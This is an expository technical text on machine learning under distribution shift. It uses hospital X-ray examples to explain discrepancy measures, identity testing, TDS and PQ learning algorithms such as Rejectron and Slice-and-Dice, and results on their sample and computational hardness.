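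Nobody knows a general way to compute the best learner for a pool efficiently. Dughmi and Pour also proved that many practical methods cannot achieve the same saving in labels. These methods have access to the class only through an *ERM oracle*, a subroutine that takes any list of labelled inputs and returns a rule with the fewest errors on it. A learner that makes only polynomially many calls to the oracle needs close to m² labels in some classes, even if it knows the marginal exactly.

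The paper's example starts with rules that have a limited number of exceptions, as before, and adds one rule, f, that labels every input by a coin toss. A learner that knows f needs only a few labels to choose between f and the two constant rules. A learner that has only the oracle must first discover f. If it submits 100 examples labelled by f, some of the other rules also fit them perfectly, and the oracle may return one of those. Submitting lists that the learner makes up doesn't help either. With a million inputs, up to 10,000 exceptions and 100 labels from f, the paper's bound on the chance that any one call reveals f is 5 × 10⁻²². This rules out a general-purpose method, but a learner for one particular class could still use what is known about that class.

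### When only some marginals are possible

So far the certifier has had to be sound for every marginal. A hospital may be able to rule out some marginals, which might make the learner's task easier.

The result for the OIG learner still holds if the hospital can rule out marginals only because they include inputs that cannot occur, such as children at a hospital that treats none. The proof requires the certifier to be sound on pools, and a pool of permitted inputs is still permitted.

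Other restrictions can make the OIG learner and ERM inadequate. Suppose every X-ray carries a stamp identifying the marginal it came from, and the rules in the class ignore the stamp. A learner that reads the stamp can look up the right specialist and match it exactly, with no extra data. ERM and the OIG learner gain nothing from the stamp, and Dughmi and Pour show that in some families of this kind, neither is relatively smart. Real X-rays can be nearly as revealing, as Zech and colleagues found with their network for recognising hospital systems.

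There are also families in which no learner is relatively smart. One consists of the uniform distributions on the random sets from the lower bound, for all large n. A certifier for the specialist on S no longer needs a uniformity test, because it can check that every input belongs to S. Any two sets share so few members that a handful of inputs from the wrong set would almost certainly fail this check. Specialists can therefore certify low errors with small samples whose size doesn't grow with n. But a learner that has to work out which of the exponentially many sets it faces still needs nearly n labels, and n can be arbitrarily large.

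If we then admit all marginals, the task becomes possible again, because the OIG learner is relatively smart in that setting. If we admit only one marginal, the task is trivial, since the learner can be the specialist. The difficulty can therefore rise and then fall as the family grows. This cannot happen in ordinary learning, where adding marginals never makes the learner's task easier. Here, adding marginals also makes certification harder. A certifier for S must give guarantees that hold even for marginals concentrated on a small part of S, which raises the rates it can certify and so lowers the standard the learner must meet.

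### Is a certifiable rate the right standard?

The OIG learner's error on each marginal doesn't depend on which other marginals are considered possible. Yet the learner fails the "relatively smart" standard in the family of random sets and meets it when all marginals are allowed. "Relatively smart" therefore describes a learner's performance relative to what can be certified, and a hospital can't infer from the label alone that its patients will receive accurate diagnoses.

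The standard also does not count guarantees that are true but cannot be certified. With 50 examples from a million uniform inputs, a relatively smart learner may have a much higher error than the majority learner's 1%. A designer with good independent reasons to expect uniform inputs, perhaps because the hospital selects patients by lottery, would do better to ignore the standard and use the majority learner.

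Dughmi and Pour argue for certifiability on the grounds that uncertifiable guarantees are "arguably non-actionable", since nobody can tell from the unlabelled data whether they apply. This is convincing if the hospital must make a decision before it has any labels, such as whether to pay for a labelling project, but less convincing once it has them. On uniform inputs, the majority learner's predictor makes no errors on 50 held-out examples about 60% of the time. When that happens, the exact binomial bound on its error is 5.8% with 95% confidence, whatever the marginal. The lowest sound certificate from 50 unlabelled inputs was 43.9%. The two bounds are for slightly different quantities, since the first is on one predictor's error and the second is on a learner's average error, but the labels clearly provide much more information.

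Hospital B has no such labels, but these theorems don't cover the move there either.

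## Testing only for shifts that can raise the error

To certify a predictor at Hospital B, the certifier has to compare B's patients with A's, and detecting every possible difference between their input distributions can take more patients than have ever lived. But most differences don't raise the error. If the true labelling rule belongs to the learner's class, the predictor's errors are exactly the inputs on which it disagrees with that rule. The certifier doesn't know the true rule, but can check, for every rule in the class, whether the inputs on which that rule and the predictor disagree are more common at B than at A. If they never are, the predictor's error is no higher at B than at A, however else the hospitals differ.

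### Discrepancy relative to a predictor

The largest increase in disagreement that such a search can find for a predictor h is disc(h), the discrepancy from the classical bound.

Suppose a rule f\* in the class labels every patient at both hospitals correctly, so that λ is zero. Then h's error at either hospital is its disagreement with f\* there, which grows by at most disc(h) in the move:

error of h at B ≤ error of h at A + disc(h).

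Held-out labels bound the error at A, and disc(h) depends only on unlabelled inputs.

For example, suppose A's program scores each X-ray for cloudiness from 0 to 10, and the scores of A's patients are spread evenly over that range. The true rule is "sick above 5.1", and the learner picks h, "sick above 5", so h errs on the 1% of A's patients who score between 5 and 5.1. If the class consists of thresholds, h disagrees with the rule "sick above t" exactly on the scores between 5 and t. So disc(h) is the largest amount by which B's share of patients in an interval with one end at 5 exceeds A's share in the same interval.

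Now suppose B has no borderline patients. Half of B's patients score below 1 and half above 9, with scores spread evenly within each range. The total variation distance from A is 80%. But no interval with an end at 5 contains a larger share of B's patients than of A's. For example, the interval from 5 to 9.5 contains 25% of B's patients and 45% of A's, and the interval from 5 to 10 contains half of the patients at each hospital. The discrepancy is therefore zero, so the bound on h's error at B is 1%, while the actual error is zero.

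Suppose instead that B is the same as A except that 4% of patients have moved from scores below 1 to scores between 5 and 5.1. The total variation distance is now only 4%, but that interval contains 5% of B's patients. The discrepancy is 4%, and the bound is 5%, which equals h's error at B. A hospital that judged the two shifts by total variation would worry more about the first, even though the second raises h's error more.

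In *Domain Adaptation*, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) introduced the term "discrepancy distance" for the largest change in disagreement, up or down, between any two rules in the class. They used this measure because a distance like total variation can be large even when a predictor transfers well, but theirs can also be large when a move is harmless. At the hospital without borderline patients, the thresholds 1 and 9 never disagree, whereas at A they disagree on 80% of patients, so the discrepancy distance is 80%. Counting only increases would lower it to 40%, because the thresholds 9 and 10 disagree on 50% of patients there and on 10% at A. Also fixing one of the two rules as h lowers it to zero.

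Unlike total variation, disc(h) also depends on the direction of the move. *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation* (2020) discusses this kind of asymmetry. A learner trained at the hospital without borderline patients could put its threshold anywhere between 1 and 9. If the learned threshold were 5 and the hospital exported the program to A, disc(h) would be 40%, because the true threshold might be 9 and 40% of A's patients score between 5 and 9.

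### Leaving out rules that cannot be true

Even this measure can be too cautious. Suppose all of B's patients are very ill and score above 9. The program gets them all right, yet disc(h) is 50%, because the rule "everyone is healthy" disagrees with h on all of B's patients but only half of A's. That rule can't be the true one, since h would then have an error of 50% at A. If the certifier considers only thresholds that disagree with h on at most 2% of A's patients (those between 4.8 and 5.2), the largest increase in disagreement from A to B is zero.

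Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, call this restricted maximum the *localized discrepancy*. Each predictor has a neighbourhood of rules, and the maximum is taken only over that neighbourhood. The derivation above still works if the learner guarantees that the true rule is in its predictor's neighbourhood. Any such learner becomes a TDS learner by testing the localized discrepancy of its output and accepting when the test passes. A smaller neighbourhood requires a more accurate learner, while a larger one makes the test harder.

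Localization can also reduce the false alarms that the basic definition of TDS learning allows. For some classes and Gaussian training inputs, Chandrasekaran and colleagues built learners that are guaranteed to accept a wide family of test marginals, including some with several peaks or heavy tails. These marginals can be far from the Gaussian in total variation.

### Estimating the discrepancy from samples

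Measuring disc(h) is an ordinary learning problem. We give each of A's X-rays the label that h would give it and each of B's the opposite label, weight the two hospitals equally, and look for the rule in the class with the lowest error rate. That rate is (1 − disc(h))/2. At the hospital with extra borderline patients, the best threshold is 5.1. Its error is 48%, which gives the discrepancy of 4%. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Based on Source-guided Discrepancy* (2018) also estimates a discrepancy by training a classifier, and proves that the estimate converges to the true value as the samples grow.

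For thresholds, the sampling margin is small. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the sampling error on all intervals that start at 5 and run upwards, and its margin is the same as Hoeffding's margin for a single interval. Suppose A has 10,000 held-out labelled X-rays and B has 10,000 unlabelled ones. We need one margin for h's error at A and one for the interval shares at each hospital, and each is about 1.5 points if the whole certificate is to hold with 95% confidence. So

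error of h at B ≤ observed error at A + observed discrepancy + 4.6 points.

If the shares in the samples exactly match those in the examples, the certificate is 5.6% for the hospital without borderline patients and 9.6% for the one with extra borderline patients.

For other classes, the margin depends on the VC dimension d. Fixing h doesn't change d, because each way of labelling a set of inputs corresponds to exactly one way of disagreeing with h on them. So on the order of d/ε² inputs from each hospital are enough to estimate disc(h) to within ε. Mansour and colleagues credit Kifer and colleagues (2004) with showing that this type of distance can be estimated when the VC dimension is finite.

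### Identity testing against a limited class

A certifier that only has to accept or reject may need less data than one that estimates disc(h). Bun and colleagues study the underlying test on its own, without a predictor. The tester knows a reference distribution, such as A's marginal, and receives samples from an unknown one. It also has a class of *distinguishers*, which are yes-or-no questions about an input. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must satisfy two conditions:

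- **Completeness.** If the unknown distribution equals the reference, the tester accepts.
- **Soundness.** If the share of inputs with the answer "yes" differs between the two distributions by more than ε for some question in the class, the tester rejects.

If the class contains every possible question, this is the usual test for total variation distance.

Their motivating example concerns people with a certain disease, each described by n yes-or-no features. In the general population, all combinations of features are equally common. The tester must decide whether they are also equally common among people with the disease, in which case the features don't help to predict it, or whether some small decision tree picks out a group that is overrepresented among those people. A decision tree checks one feature at a time, and each result determines which feature it checks next.

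For each tree, the simplest tester compares the share of the sample in the tree's group with the share in the general population, and it rejects if the two shares differ by more than ε/2 for any tree. With 100 features and ten questions per tree, there are fewer than 4 × 10²⁷ trees. Checking them one by one would be far too slow, but the required sample grows only with the logarithm of their number. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 54,000 patients are enough for ε = 5% and 95% confidence. Testing the same features for every possible shift would require on the order of 10¹⁵ patients.

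Bun and colleagues prove that this method needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² samples for any class of VC dimension d. For trees of size s on n features, d is at most on the order of s·log(ns). The result also covers continuous inputs, for which no finite sample is enough to test total variation distance.

#### From questions about patients to questions about errors

A test that only compares how often each rule in the learner's class predicts "sick" can miss a harmful shift. Suppose the class contains only "sick if feverish" and "sick if coughing". At both hospitals, half of the patients have a fever and half have a cough, so each rule predicts "sick" equally often at both and the test finds no difference. But at A, 95% of patients have both symptoms or neither, while at B the symptoms are independent. If the learner chose the fever rule and the cough rule is true, its error rises from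 5% at A to 50% at B.

The certifier therefore has to check whether the predictor and a given rule *disagree* about a patient. If it has only a tester built for the original class, it can use a construction by Bun and colleagues, which Stavropoulos adapts to a learned predictor. The certifier first checks that h labels about the same share of patients sick at both hospitals. Then it builds two artificial samples. One combines the patients from B that h labels sick with the patients from A that h labels healthy, in A's proportions, and the other does the reverse. In the example, half of the first sample is feverish patients from B, of whom 50% cough, and half is patients without fever from A, of whom 5% cough. Only 27.5% of the patients in this sample cough, compared with 50% at A, so the tester rejects.

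This works because a predictor can disagree with a rule in only two ways, and each artificial sample isolates one of them. If h's disagreement with some rule has changed by more than 7ε, at least one of the three checks will show a difference larger than ε, apart from sampling error.

### How well the class can match coin tosses

The VC dimension describes the worst set of inputs, which may never occur at Hospital A. *Rademacher complexity* also takes the marginal into account. To measure it, we draw m inputs, toss a coin for each, and search the class for the rule that best matches either the tosses or their opposites. If that rule matches a fraction a of the tosses, the score is |2a − 1|. The Rademacher complexity R(m) is the average score over many samples and tosses.

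With 100 inputs, a class with a single rule scores about 8% on average from luck alone, while a class that can label the inputs in every possible way always scores 100%. Suppose A's patients have only twenty different records, all equally common. In a sample of 10,000, about 500 patients share each record, and any rule must give all 500 the same label although their coins differ. Even the class of all possible rules then scores below 4% on average.

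A class that matches coin tosses well will also pick up accidental differences between a sample and its population. Mansour and colleagues use this connection to bound the sampling error of the discrepancy. A hospital can use its own unlabelled X-rays to calculate how well the class matches coin tosses, and the resulting margin can be smaller than one based on the VC dimension.

#### An upper bound on the sample size

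Bun and colleagues use the score as part of the test. Suppose A's marginal has R(m) ≤ ε/16. The tester draws m inputs from B, plus on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² more, and calculates the class's score on them. If the score is too high, the tester rejects, because inputs from A's marginal would very probably have had a low score. If the score is low, the observed share for every question in the class is close to the true share at B, so the tester can safely compare these shares with A's. The score check is needed because a low score at A doesn't guarantee accurate estimates at B.

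#### A lower bound, and the gap between them

If R(m) is above 4ε and m is at least a constant divided by ε², every tester needs on the order of √m samples. The proof is similar to the earlier argument about pools of patients. We draw m patients from A and split them into two groups by tossing a coin for each. Because R(m) is high, some question in the class usually has a noticeably larger share of "yes" answers in one group than in the other. At least one of the groups, treated as a population of its own, must then differ from A by more than ε on that question. But a sample of far fewer than √m random visits from that group will probably contain no repeats, and without repeats it looks like a sample from A.

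The two bounds differ by a square, and each is nearly exact for some classes. Unions of k intervals on a line can match any tosses on k inputs, so R(k) is 100%. An existing tester for this class needs only on the order of √k/ε² samples, in line with the lower bound. Bun and colleagues show that for certain other classes, whose VC dimension is about d·log d, a tester that can handle any reference distribution needs on the order of d samples, which nearly matches the upper bound. If k and d are both 10,000 and ε is fixed, the first tester needs about 100 samples and the second about 10,000, ignoring constants. We can't determine from Rademacher complexity alone which of the two rates applies to a class.

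### How many samples agnostic TDS learning needs

Stavropoulos proved that identity testing is what agnostic TDS learning adds to ordinary agnostic learning. His result applies to his stricter version of TDS learning, in which an accepted predictor must have a shift multiaccuracy error of at most ε.

In one direction, an agnostic learner and an identity tester for the class can be combined into a TDS learner. The agnostic learner produces a predictor h with low multiaccuracy error at A, and the tester uses the artificial samples described above to check that disc(h) is small. The shift multiaccuracy error is at most the sum of these two quantities, so h meets the condition whenever the tests pass.

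Conversely, any such TDS learner can serve as an identity tester. We label all of A's patients "healthy" and give the learner B's patients as test inputs. Suppose it accepts and outputs h. The rule "everyone is healthy" has no training errors, so h can call at most a share ε of B's patients sick. For any other rule f, the training error is the share of A's patients whom f calls sick, and h's disagreement with f at B can exceed that share by at most ε. The share of patients whom f calls sick is therefore at most 2ε higher at B than at A. If the class also contains the opposite of each rule, the same argument shows that this share is at most 2ε lower at B, so an accepted B differs from A by at most 2ε on every rule in the class.

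The bounds for identity testing carry over to TDS learning. If R(m) ≤ ε, a TDS learner can achieve an error on the order of ε using about m times a polynomial in 1/ε samples. If R(m) is above a constant times ε, and m is again at least a constant divided by ε², every TDS learner needs on the order of √m samples. These bounds were the first general characterisation of how much data agnostic TDS learning requires. Researchers already had a similar one for testable agnostic learning, which involves no second hospital.

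TDS learning compares less favourably with ordinary learning. In the earlier hidden-feature example, where one of n features is the diagnosis, a learner that knew the marginal needed only about 50 labels, however large n was. But for any fixed m, once n is large enough, some feature will match the coin tosses on all m patients. R(m) is then close to 100%, so the number of samples a TDS learner needs grows without limit as n grows. The difficulty lies in checking that no feature has become much more common at B, since the rule at A is easy to learn.

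The lower bound holds even if some rule in the class labels all of A's patients correctly, because every patient in the proof has the label "healthy". This result, which Stavropoulos calls surprising, partly reflects how strict his condition is. No predictor can satisfy it at the hospital where every patient scores above 9. The true rule has no training errors, so h must call almost all of these patients sick. But "everyone is healthy" has a training error of 49%, so h can disagree with it on at most 49% + ε of them. The learner therefore has to reject, even though it could safely accept if we assume that one threshold is right at both hospitals.

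### If the true rule is outside the class

The certificate is reliable only if the assumption about the class holds. Suppose scores above 9.5 come from metal implants in healthy patients, so the true rule is "sick between 5.1 and 9.5", which is not a threshold. At A, h errs on 6% of patients. At the hospital without borderline patients, h errs on the 25% of patients who score above 9.5. But the unlabelled X-rays are the same as before, so disc(h) relative to thresholds is still zero, and the certificate is 6%, ignoring sampling margins. The full classical bound still holds because it adds a joint error λ of 30%, but the hospital can't calculate λ without B's labels.

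A larger class gives some protection. If the certifier allows for intervals as well as thresholds, it has to consider that everyone above 9 might be healthy. These patients make up 10% of A and 50% of B, so disc(h) rises to 40% and the certificate to 46%. This bound is true, but the certifier would add the same 40 points even if the true rule were a threshold and h made no errors at B.

Larger classes also generally require more data. If the class contains every possible rule, disc(h) equals the total variation distance between the two marginals, so the certifier is again testing for every shift.

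## Rejecting a whole test set or single inputs

A hospital with enough X-rays to estimate disc(h) still has to find the rule in the class whose disagreement with h grows the most. If the rules are lines in the plane and each X-ray is a point, a computer only has to try the lines through two of the points, and 10,000 X-rays from each hospital give about 200 million such lines. But if each X-ray has 100 measurements instead of two, it takes 100 points to determine a boundary, and there are about 10²⁷² ways to choose them.

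Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that no method avoids this problem in general unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Given a set of points from each hospital, it is NP-hard even to tell whether the discrepancy for halfspaces is close to 0 or close to 1.

The proof starts from a problem known to be NP-hard. We are given points labelled "sick" or "healthy" and told that either some halfspace gets nearly all the labels right, or no halfspace or quadratic boundary does much better than a coin toss. The problem is to decide which. Let the healthy points be A's patients and the sick ones B's. If a halfspace gets nearly all the labels right, it disagrees with the rule "everyone is healthy" on almost nobody at A and almost everybody at B, so the discrepancy is close to 1. Conversely, if two halfspaces disagree much more often in one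 group than in the other, their disagreement is a quadratic rule that predicts the labels much better than a coin toss, which is impossible in the second case. The theorem is about the discrepancy in which both rules vary, but the proof also covers disc(h) when h gives everyone the same label.

This does not yet show that TDS learning is hard, because a TDS learner may reject B for any reason as long as the marginals differ. It could use a test that is faster to compute than the discrepancy. Nobody knew until 2026 whether a fast TDS learner existed for halfspaces under arbitrary training marginals. The answer came from PQ learning, in which the learner rejects single inputs.

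### Rejecting inputs that are too common at the new hospital

The simplest selector compares how common an input is at the two hospitals. A proposal on an online forum, earlier than PQ learning, was to keep an input x with probability

min(1, k·P(x)/Q(x)),

where P(x) and Q(x) are its probabilities at A and B, and k is a limit chosen in advance. With k = 10, the selector keeps every input that is up to ten times as common at B as at A. It keeps an input that is 40 times as common a quarter of the time.

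If the selector rejects every input that is more than ten times as common at B as at A, each remaining input contributes at most ten times as much to the error at B as at A. A predictor with an error of 0.25% at A therefore errs on at most 2.5% of B's patients. The selector also rejects at most a tenth of A's patients, because inputs that much more common at B can't make up more than a tenth of A. With a cutoff of k instead of ten, an error of e at A gives an error of at most k·e at B and a rejection rate of at most 1/k at A. Setting k to 1/√e makes both limits √e, so for a predictor with an error of 1% at A, both limits are 10%.

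This selector needs no assumption about the class of rules, but it needs the ratio P(x)/Q(x) for every input. It can also reject far too many inputs. For example, if each X-ray carries a date, every X-ray from B is new, so the selector rejects nearly all of them. The proposal's author pointed out this problem.

### A selector that looks for disagreement

*Rejectron*, the algorithm with which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced PQ learning, ignores the date unless some rule in the class depends on it. It takes these steps:

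1. Let h be a rule with the fewest errors on A's labelled X-rays.
2. Among the rules that agree with h on all of A's X-rays, find the one that disagrees with h on the most X-rays from B that are still in use.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of B's X-rays, reject every input on which they disagree and go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

In an earlier example, A's healthy patients scored below 4 for cloudiness, its sick patients scored between 6 and 9, and 20% of B's patients scored above 9. Suppose the rules are intervals and h is "sick above 5". The rule "sick between 5 and 9" agrees with h on everyone at A but disagrees with it on 20% of B's patients, so Rejectron rejects all scores above 9. If B has hardly any patients between 4 and 6, every other interval that fits A's data agrees with h on nearly all the remaining patients, and the procedure stops. B can then use the program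 for 80% of its patients, whereas a TDS learner for intervals that detected the same problem would have to reject the whole test set.

Each round removes more than a fraction ε of B's X-rays, so for ε = 5% there are fewer than 20 rounds. The error guarantee holds because the true rule is always one of the candidates in step 2. If h were wrong about more than 5% of B's X-rays and the selector still kept them, the true rule would disagree with h on those X-rays, and the procedure would not stop. The selector never rejects an X-ray in A's training sample, so if that sample is large enough relative to the VC dimension, the selector will reject few X-rays from A's future patients.

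The learner can't choose the selector until it has B's X-rays. Suppose h mislabels one kind of X-ray that looks ordinary and makes up one in 10,000 at A. A's data would give no basis for rejecting this kind, but all of B's X-rays might be of it. Goldwasser and colleagues tested a similar case by training a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters and filling the test set with copies of some that it got wrong. A simple version of their method reached high accuracy and rejected mostly the copies. When they mixed capitals into the test set instead, it rejected mostly capitals. This version compares pairs of rules with each other instead of with h. It needs no labels and works with any predictor, but it may reject inputs unnecessarily.

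### The price in data

With n labelled X-rays from A, n unlabelled ones from B and a class of VC dimension d, Rejectron rejects at most ε\* of A's patients and errs on at most 2ε\* of B's with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ε\* = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n.

For lines in the plane and δ = 5%, 10,000 X-rays from each hospital give limits of about 16% for rejections and 32% for errors. With a million X-rays from each hospital, the limits fall to 1.9% and 3.7%.

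Without a shift, the error of ordinary learning in the realizable setting falls roughly as d/n, much faster than √(d/n). Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no PQ learner can improve on the √(d/n) rate. An example shows why. Suppose 10,000 rare kinds of patient each make up one in a million of A's patients. B treats only these kinds, all equally often, and exactly 100 of the kinds are sick. A million labelled records from A will miss about 3,700 of the kinds, and about 1% of those are sick. If the learner rejects a missing kind, it rejects one in a million of A's patients. If it calls the kind healthy, it is wrong with probability 1%, and the mistake affects one in 10,000 of B's patients. Either choice adds an average of one in a million to the sum of the error rate on B and the rejection rate on A, so the 3,700 kinds add about 0.37% in total. Without a shift, calling them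 all healthy would have added only 0.0037% to the error.

If no rule is right about everyone, more data may not help. Suppose portable scanners produced a tenth of A's X-rays and all of B's, and B's doctors label one in ten of these images differently than A's doctors would. If B's labelling belongs to the class, the joint error λ is at most 1%, because B's labelling is wrong about 1% of A's patients and none of B's. But the learner can't tell which images the doctors disagree about. If it keeps all the portable images and follows A's labels, it errs on 10% of B's patients, and if it rejects them all, it rejects 10% of A's. In general, a selector that rejects at most a share η of A's patients can't guarantee an error below the order of λ/η. The best balance makes the rejection rate and the error rate both about √λ, and according to *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate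 Shift*, no better guarantee is possible in the PQ setting.

### An easier search

Step 2 of Rejectron is an empirical risk minimization (ERM) problem. It is almost the same as the search for disc(h), except that A's X-rays get a large weight. For halfspaces, this problem is NP-hard in general.

*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) replaced it with an easier problem called *reliable learning*, in which only one kind of mistake is serious. A positive reliable learner must output a rule that has almost no false alarms and misses at most slightly more sick patients than the best rule in the class with no false alarms. The labels can be arbitrary. A full reliable learner can also do the reverse and avoid missed cases.

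Their algorithm, *Slice-and-Dice*, first learns a predictor from A's records. It then takes only the patients whom the predictor classifies as healthy and mixes equal numbers from A, with their real labels, and from B, all labelled "sick". A positive reliable learner trained on this mixture finds a rule that flags many of B's patients but hardly any of A's healthy ones. The algorithm rejects the inputs that the rule flags, then repeats the procedure with B's remaining patients.

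The true rule causes no false alarms on the mixture, because A's labels are correct and all of B's patients are labelled "sick". So if many of B's remaining patients really were sick, the true rule would flag them, and the reliable learner would have to flag nearly as many. Once the learner flags hardly anyone, few of the remaining patients can be sick. For ε = 5%, reaching that point takes at most about 120 rounds. The algorithm then does the same for the patients the predictor calls sick, with the labels reversed.

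A program that learned to tell A's inputs from B's could fail without this division by predicted label. Suppose the rules are lines through the centre of the plane. A's patients are at two opposite points, and B's are at those points and another opposite pair. A's data give no information about the new points, so the selector must reject them. But a line through the centre always puts opposite points on different sides, so it can't separate both new points from both old ones. The patients predicted healthy, however, are at only one old point and one new one, which such a line can separate.

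Kalai and Kanade also proved the converse, that any fast PQ learner gives a fast reliable learner. Their construction uses healthy patients as the PQ learner's labelled training data and sick patients as its unlabelled test data, then treats every rejected input as "sick". It flags few healthy patients because the PQ learner rejects few training inputs. The two problems therefore take the same computing time, up to polynomial factors.

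### Turning a rejected test set into rejected inputs

We can easily turn a PQ learner into a TDS learner by running it, measuring how many of B's X-rays the selector rejects, and rejecting the whole test set if there are too many. If B is the same as A, the selector will reject few. In May 2026, Klivans and colleagues showed how to go the other way and build a PQ learner from any TDS learner that works for every training marginal. This direction looks much harder, because a TDS learner that rejects B doesn't identify which patients are the problem.

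#### A weak test for one patient

If a TDS learner often rejects B, this is evidence of a shift, because it would rarely have rejected A. Suppose it uses 1,000 test inputs and accepts 99% of samples from A but only 49% from B. If we start with 1,000 patients from A and replace them one at a time with patients from B, the chance of acceptance falls by 50 percentage points over 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.05 points or more. This is called a *hybrid argument* because it uses samples that mix the two distributions.

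We now stop at that replacement, fix the other 999 patients, and put any new patient in the remaining place. The learner's decision then depends only on the new patient. For some choices of the other 999, the learner accepts A's patients slightly more often than B's, and the algorithm finds such a choice by trying many at random. The resulting test is extremely weak, because the proof has to cover learners that reject B only 2% of the time. With 1,000 test inputs, the guaranteed difference in acceptance rates between the hospitals is then about one in two million.

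#### Why ordinary boosting fails

*Boosting* combines many weak tests into a strong one. The best-known method, AdaBoost, gives more weight to the inputs that earlier tests got wrong, then looks for a new test that works on the reweighted data. Here, we look for that test by running the TDS learner on the reweighted data from both hospitals. If the learner rejects, we get another weak test and can continue.

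But it may accept, which gives us a predictor that works for the *reweighted* patients of B. Suppose some group makes up half of B's patients, but the earlier tests recognised it so well that AdaBoost has reduced it to 1% of the weight. A predictor with a reweighted error of 1% can be wrong about the whole group, and so about half of B's patients. Accepting also provides no new weak test, so the boosting can't continue.

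#### Sorting patients into regions

Klivans and colleagues modified martingale boosting, a method Long and Servedio introduced in 2005. Their algorithm builds a *branching program*, a network of decision points arranged in levels. Every patient starts at the same point, and at each level a weak test sends the patient one step to the right for "probably A" or straight down for "probably B". Paths can meet again, so the number of decision points grows with the square of the number of levels, rather than exponentially as it would in a tree whose paths never met.

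At each decision point, the algorithm looks only at the patients who get there:

- If almost none of A's patients arrive, the selector rejects this region, which hardly affects the rejection rate at A.
- If almost none of B's patients arrive, the selector keeps the region and the predictor can output anything, because mistakes here hardly matter at B.
- If the TDS learner accepts when it runs on these patients, the selector keeps the region and uses a majority vote of the learner's predictors there.
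- Otherwise, the learner has rejected often enough to supply a new weak test, and the patients move on to the next level.

The patients in a region keep their original proportions, so AdaBoost's problem does not arise. If the predictor errs on at most a 4ε fraction of B's patients in each region where the learner accepted, it errs on at most a 4ε fraction of B's patients across all those regions. The other regions add a few more multiples of ε.

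Some patients may reach the last level without landing in any of the first three kinds of region. By then, the tiny differences between the tests' decisions have added up. If each test moves A's patients to the right slightly more often than B's, the average gap between the groups grows in proportion to the number of levels, T, but random variation grows only as √T. For large T, nearly all of A's remaining patients are therefore on one side and nearly all of B's on the other. The selector keeps A's side and rejects B's. (A test that says "A" for 90% of all patients would push both groups to the right, so the algorithm randomly changes some of its answers to keep the two directions balanced.)

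The number of levels must be on the order of m²·ln(1/ε), where m is the TDS learner's sample size. With m = 1,000 and ε = 5%, this is about 3 million levels and more than 4 trillion possible decision points, before any constant factor. The selector also makes random choices, so it may keep an X-ray one day and reject the same X-ray the next. No hospital would use this construction, but it matters because all these numbers are polynomial, so a fast TDS learner for a class would imply a fast PQ learner for it.

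The argument needs a learner that works for every training marginal, because it runs the learner on only those of A's patients who reach each region. Restricting a Gaussian to a region, for example, usually gives a distribution that is not Gaussian. Klivans and colleagues leave open whether the two tasks are also equivalent when the training marginal is fixed.

### Which classes are easy and which are hard

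Distribution-free TDS learning, PQ learning and reliable learning are now known to be equally hard, up to polynomial factors. So in general a hospital can't save much computing time by settling for a single yes-or-no decision about all its patients. The running time depends on the class being learned, and even simple classes can be hard.

| Class | Ordinary learning with a perfect rule | TDS, PQ and reliable learning | Agnostic learning |
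|---|---|---|---|
| Parities | Fast | Fast | No fast method known |
| Conjunctions | Fast | At least as hard as learning DNF formulas | At least as hard as learning DNF formulas |
| Halfspaces | Fast | At least as hard as learning DNF formulas | At least as hard as learning DNF formulas |

A *parity* rule outputs "sick" if a patient has an odd number of the features on some hidden list. If two records have different labels, the record containing exactly the features on which they differ is "sick", and if they have the same label, it is "healthy". By combining A's records in this way, a learner can work out the labels of many records it has never seen. Kalai and Kanade's selector rejects exactly the records whose labels can't be worked out this way. If the labels do follow a parity rule, every prediction it keeps is correct at any hospital.

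The selector also rejects few of A's patients. With 100 features, at most 100 records in any collection are not combinations of the others, so after 10,000 labelled records, the chance that a new patient from A is not a combination of them is at most about 1%. Wrong labels would ruin this method, because one mistake spreads to every label derived from it. Nobody knows a fast way to learn parities from noisy labels, and several cryptographic systems rely on the problem being hard.

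A *conjunction* requires several features together, as in "sick if there is fever, cough and low oxygen". A *DNF formula* is a list of conjunctions, and a patient is sick if at least one of them applies. Suppose the true rule is a list of ten conjunctions. One of them must apply to at least a tenth of the sick patients, and it never applies to a healthy one. A positive reliable learner for conjunctions must therefore find a rule that flags nearly a tenth of the sick patients and almost no healthy ones. If half of all patients are sick, this rule is wrong about 45% of the time, slightly better than a coin toss. Standard boosting can turn such rules into an accurate predictor, because the algorithm here has ordinary labelled data from a single distribution. A fast TDS learner for conjunctions would therefore give a fast learner for DNF formulas.

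Valiant posed the problem of learning DNF formulas in 1984. Klivans and colleagues still described it as open in May 2026, and they share the general belief that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

This difficulty also applies to halfspaces, because every conjunction is a halfspace. Checking for three features, for example, amounts to counting them and comparing the count with 2.5. The count is always a whole number, so no patient is very close to the boundary. Such a guaranteed gap, called a *margin*, often makes halfspaces easier to learn, but here the difficulty remains. There is also separate evidence that halfspaces in general are hard, since TDS learning them to an error of ε is at least as hard as learning rules that require on the order of 1/ε halfspaces to hold at once. In May 2026 it was also an open question whether such rules can be learned in polynomial time with even two halfspaces.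 Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time method exists when the number of halfspaces grows polynomially with the dimension.

These results are about the worst training marginal, so they leave room for fast methods when A's inputs have a known, convenient form.

### Asking for labels

Hospital A can also avoid the obstacle for halfspaces if its learner can choose inputs and ask for their labels before B's data arrive. For this setting, Klivans and colleagues found a PQ learner that runs in polynomial time and works for every pair of marginals.

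Suppose the boundary passes through the centre of the space and A's patients all lie at distance 1 from the centre. The learner draws random points from a Gaussian distribution and asks for their labels. It reflects every "healthy" point through the centre, then averages all the points. The components parallel to the boundary cancel out, so the average is perpendicular to the boundary, towards the sick side. With enough queries, the learner can use this direction to estimate each patient's distance from the boundary to within γ/3, for any chosen margin γ. The selector keeps only the patients whose estimated distance is at least 2γ/3. An error of γ/3 can't put any of them on the wrong side, and no patient whose true distance is γ or more is rejected.

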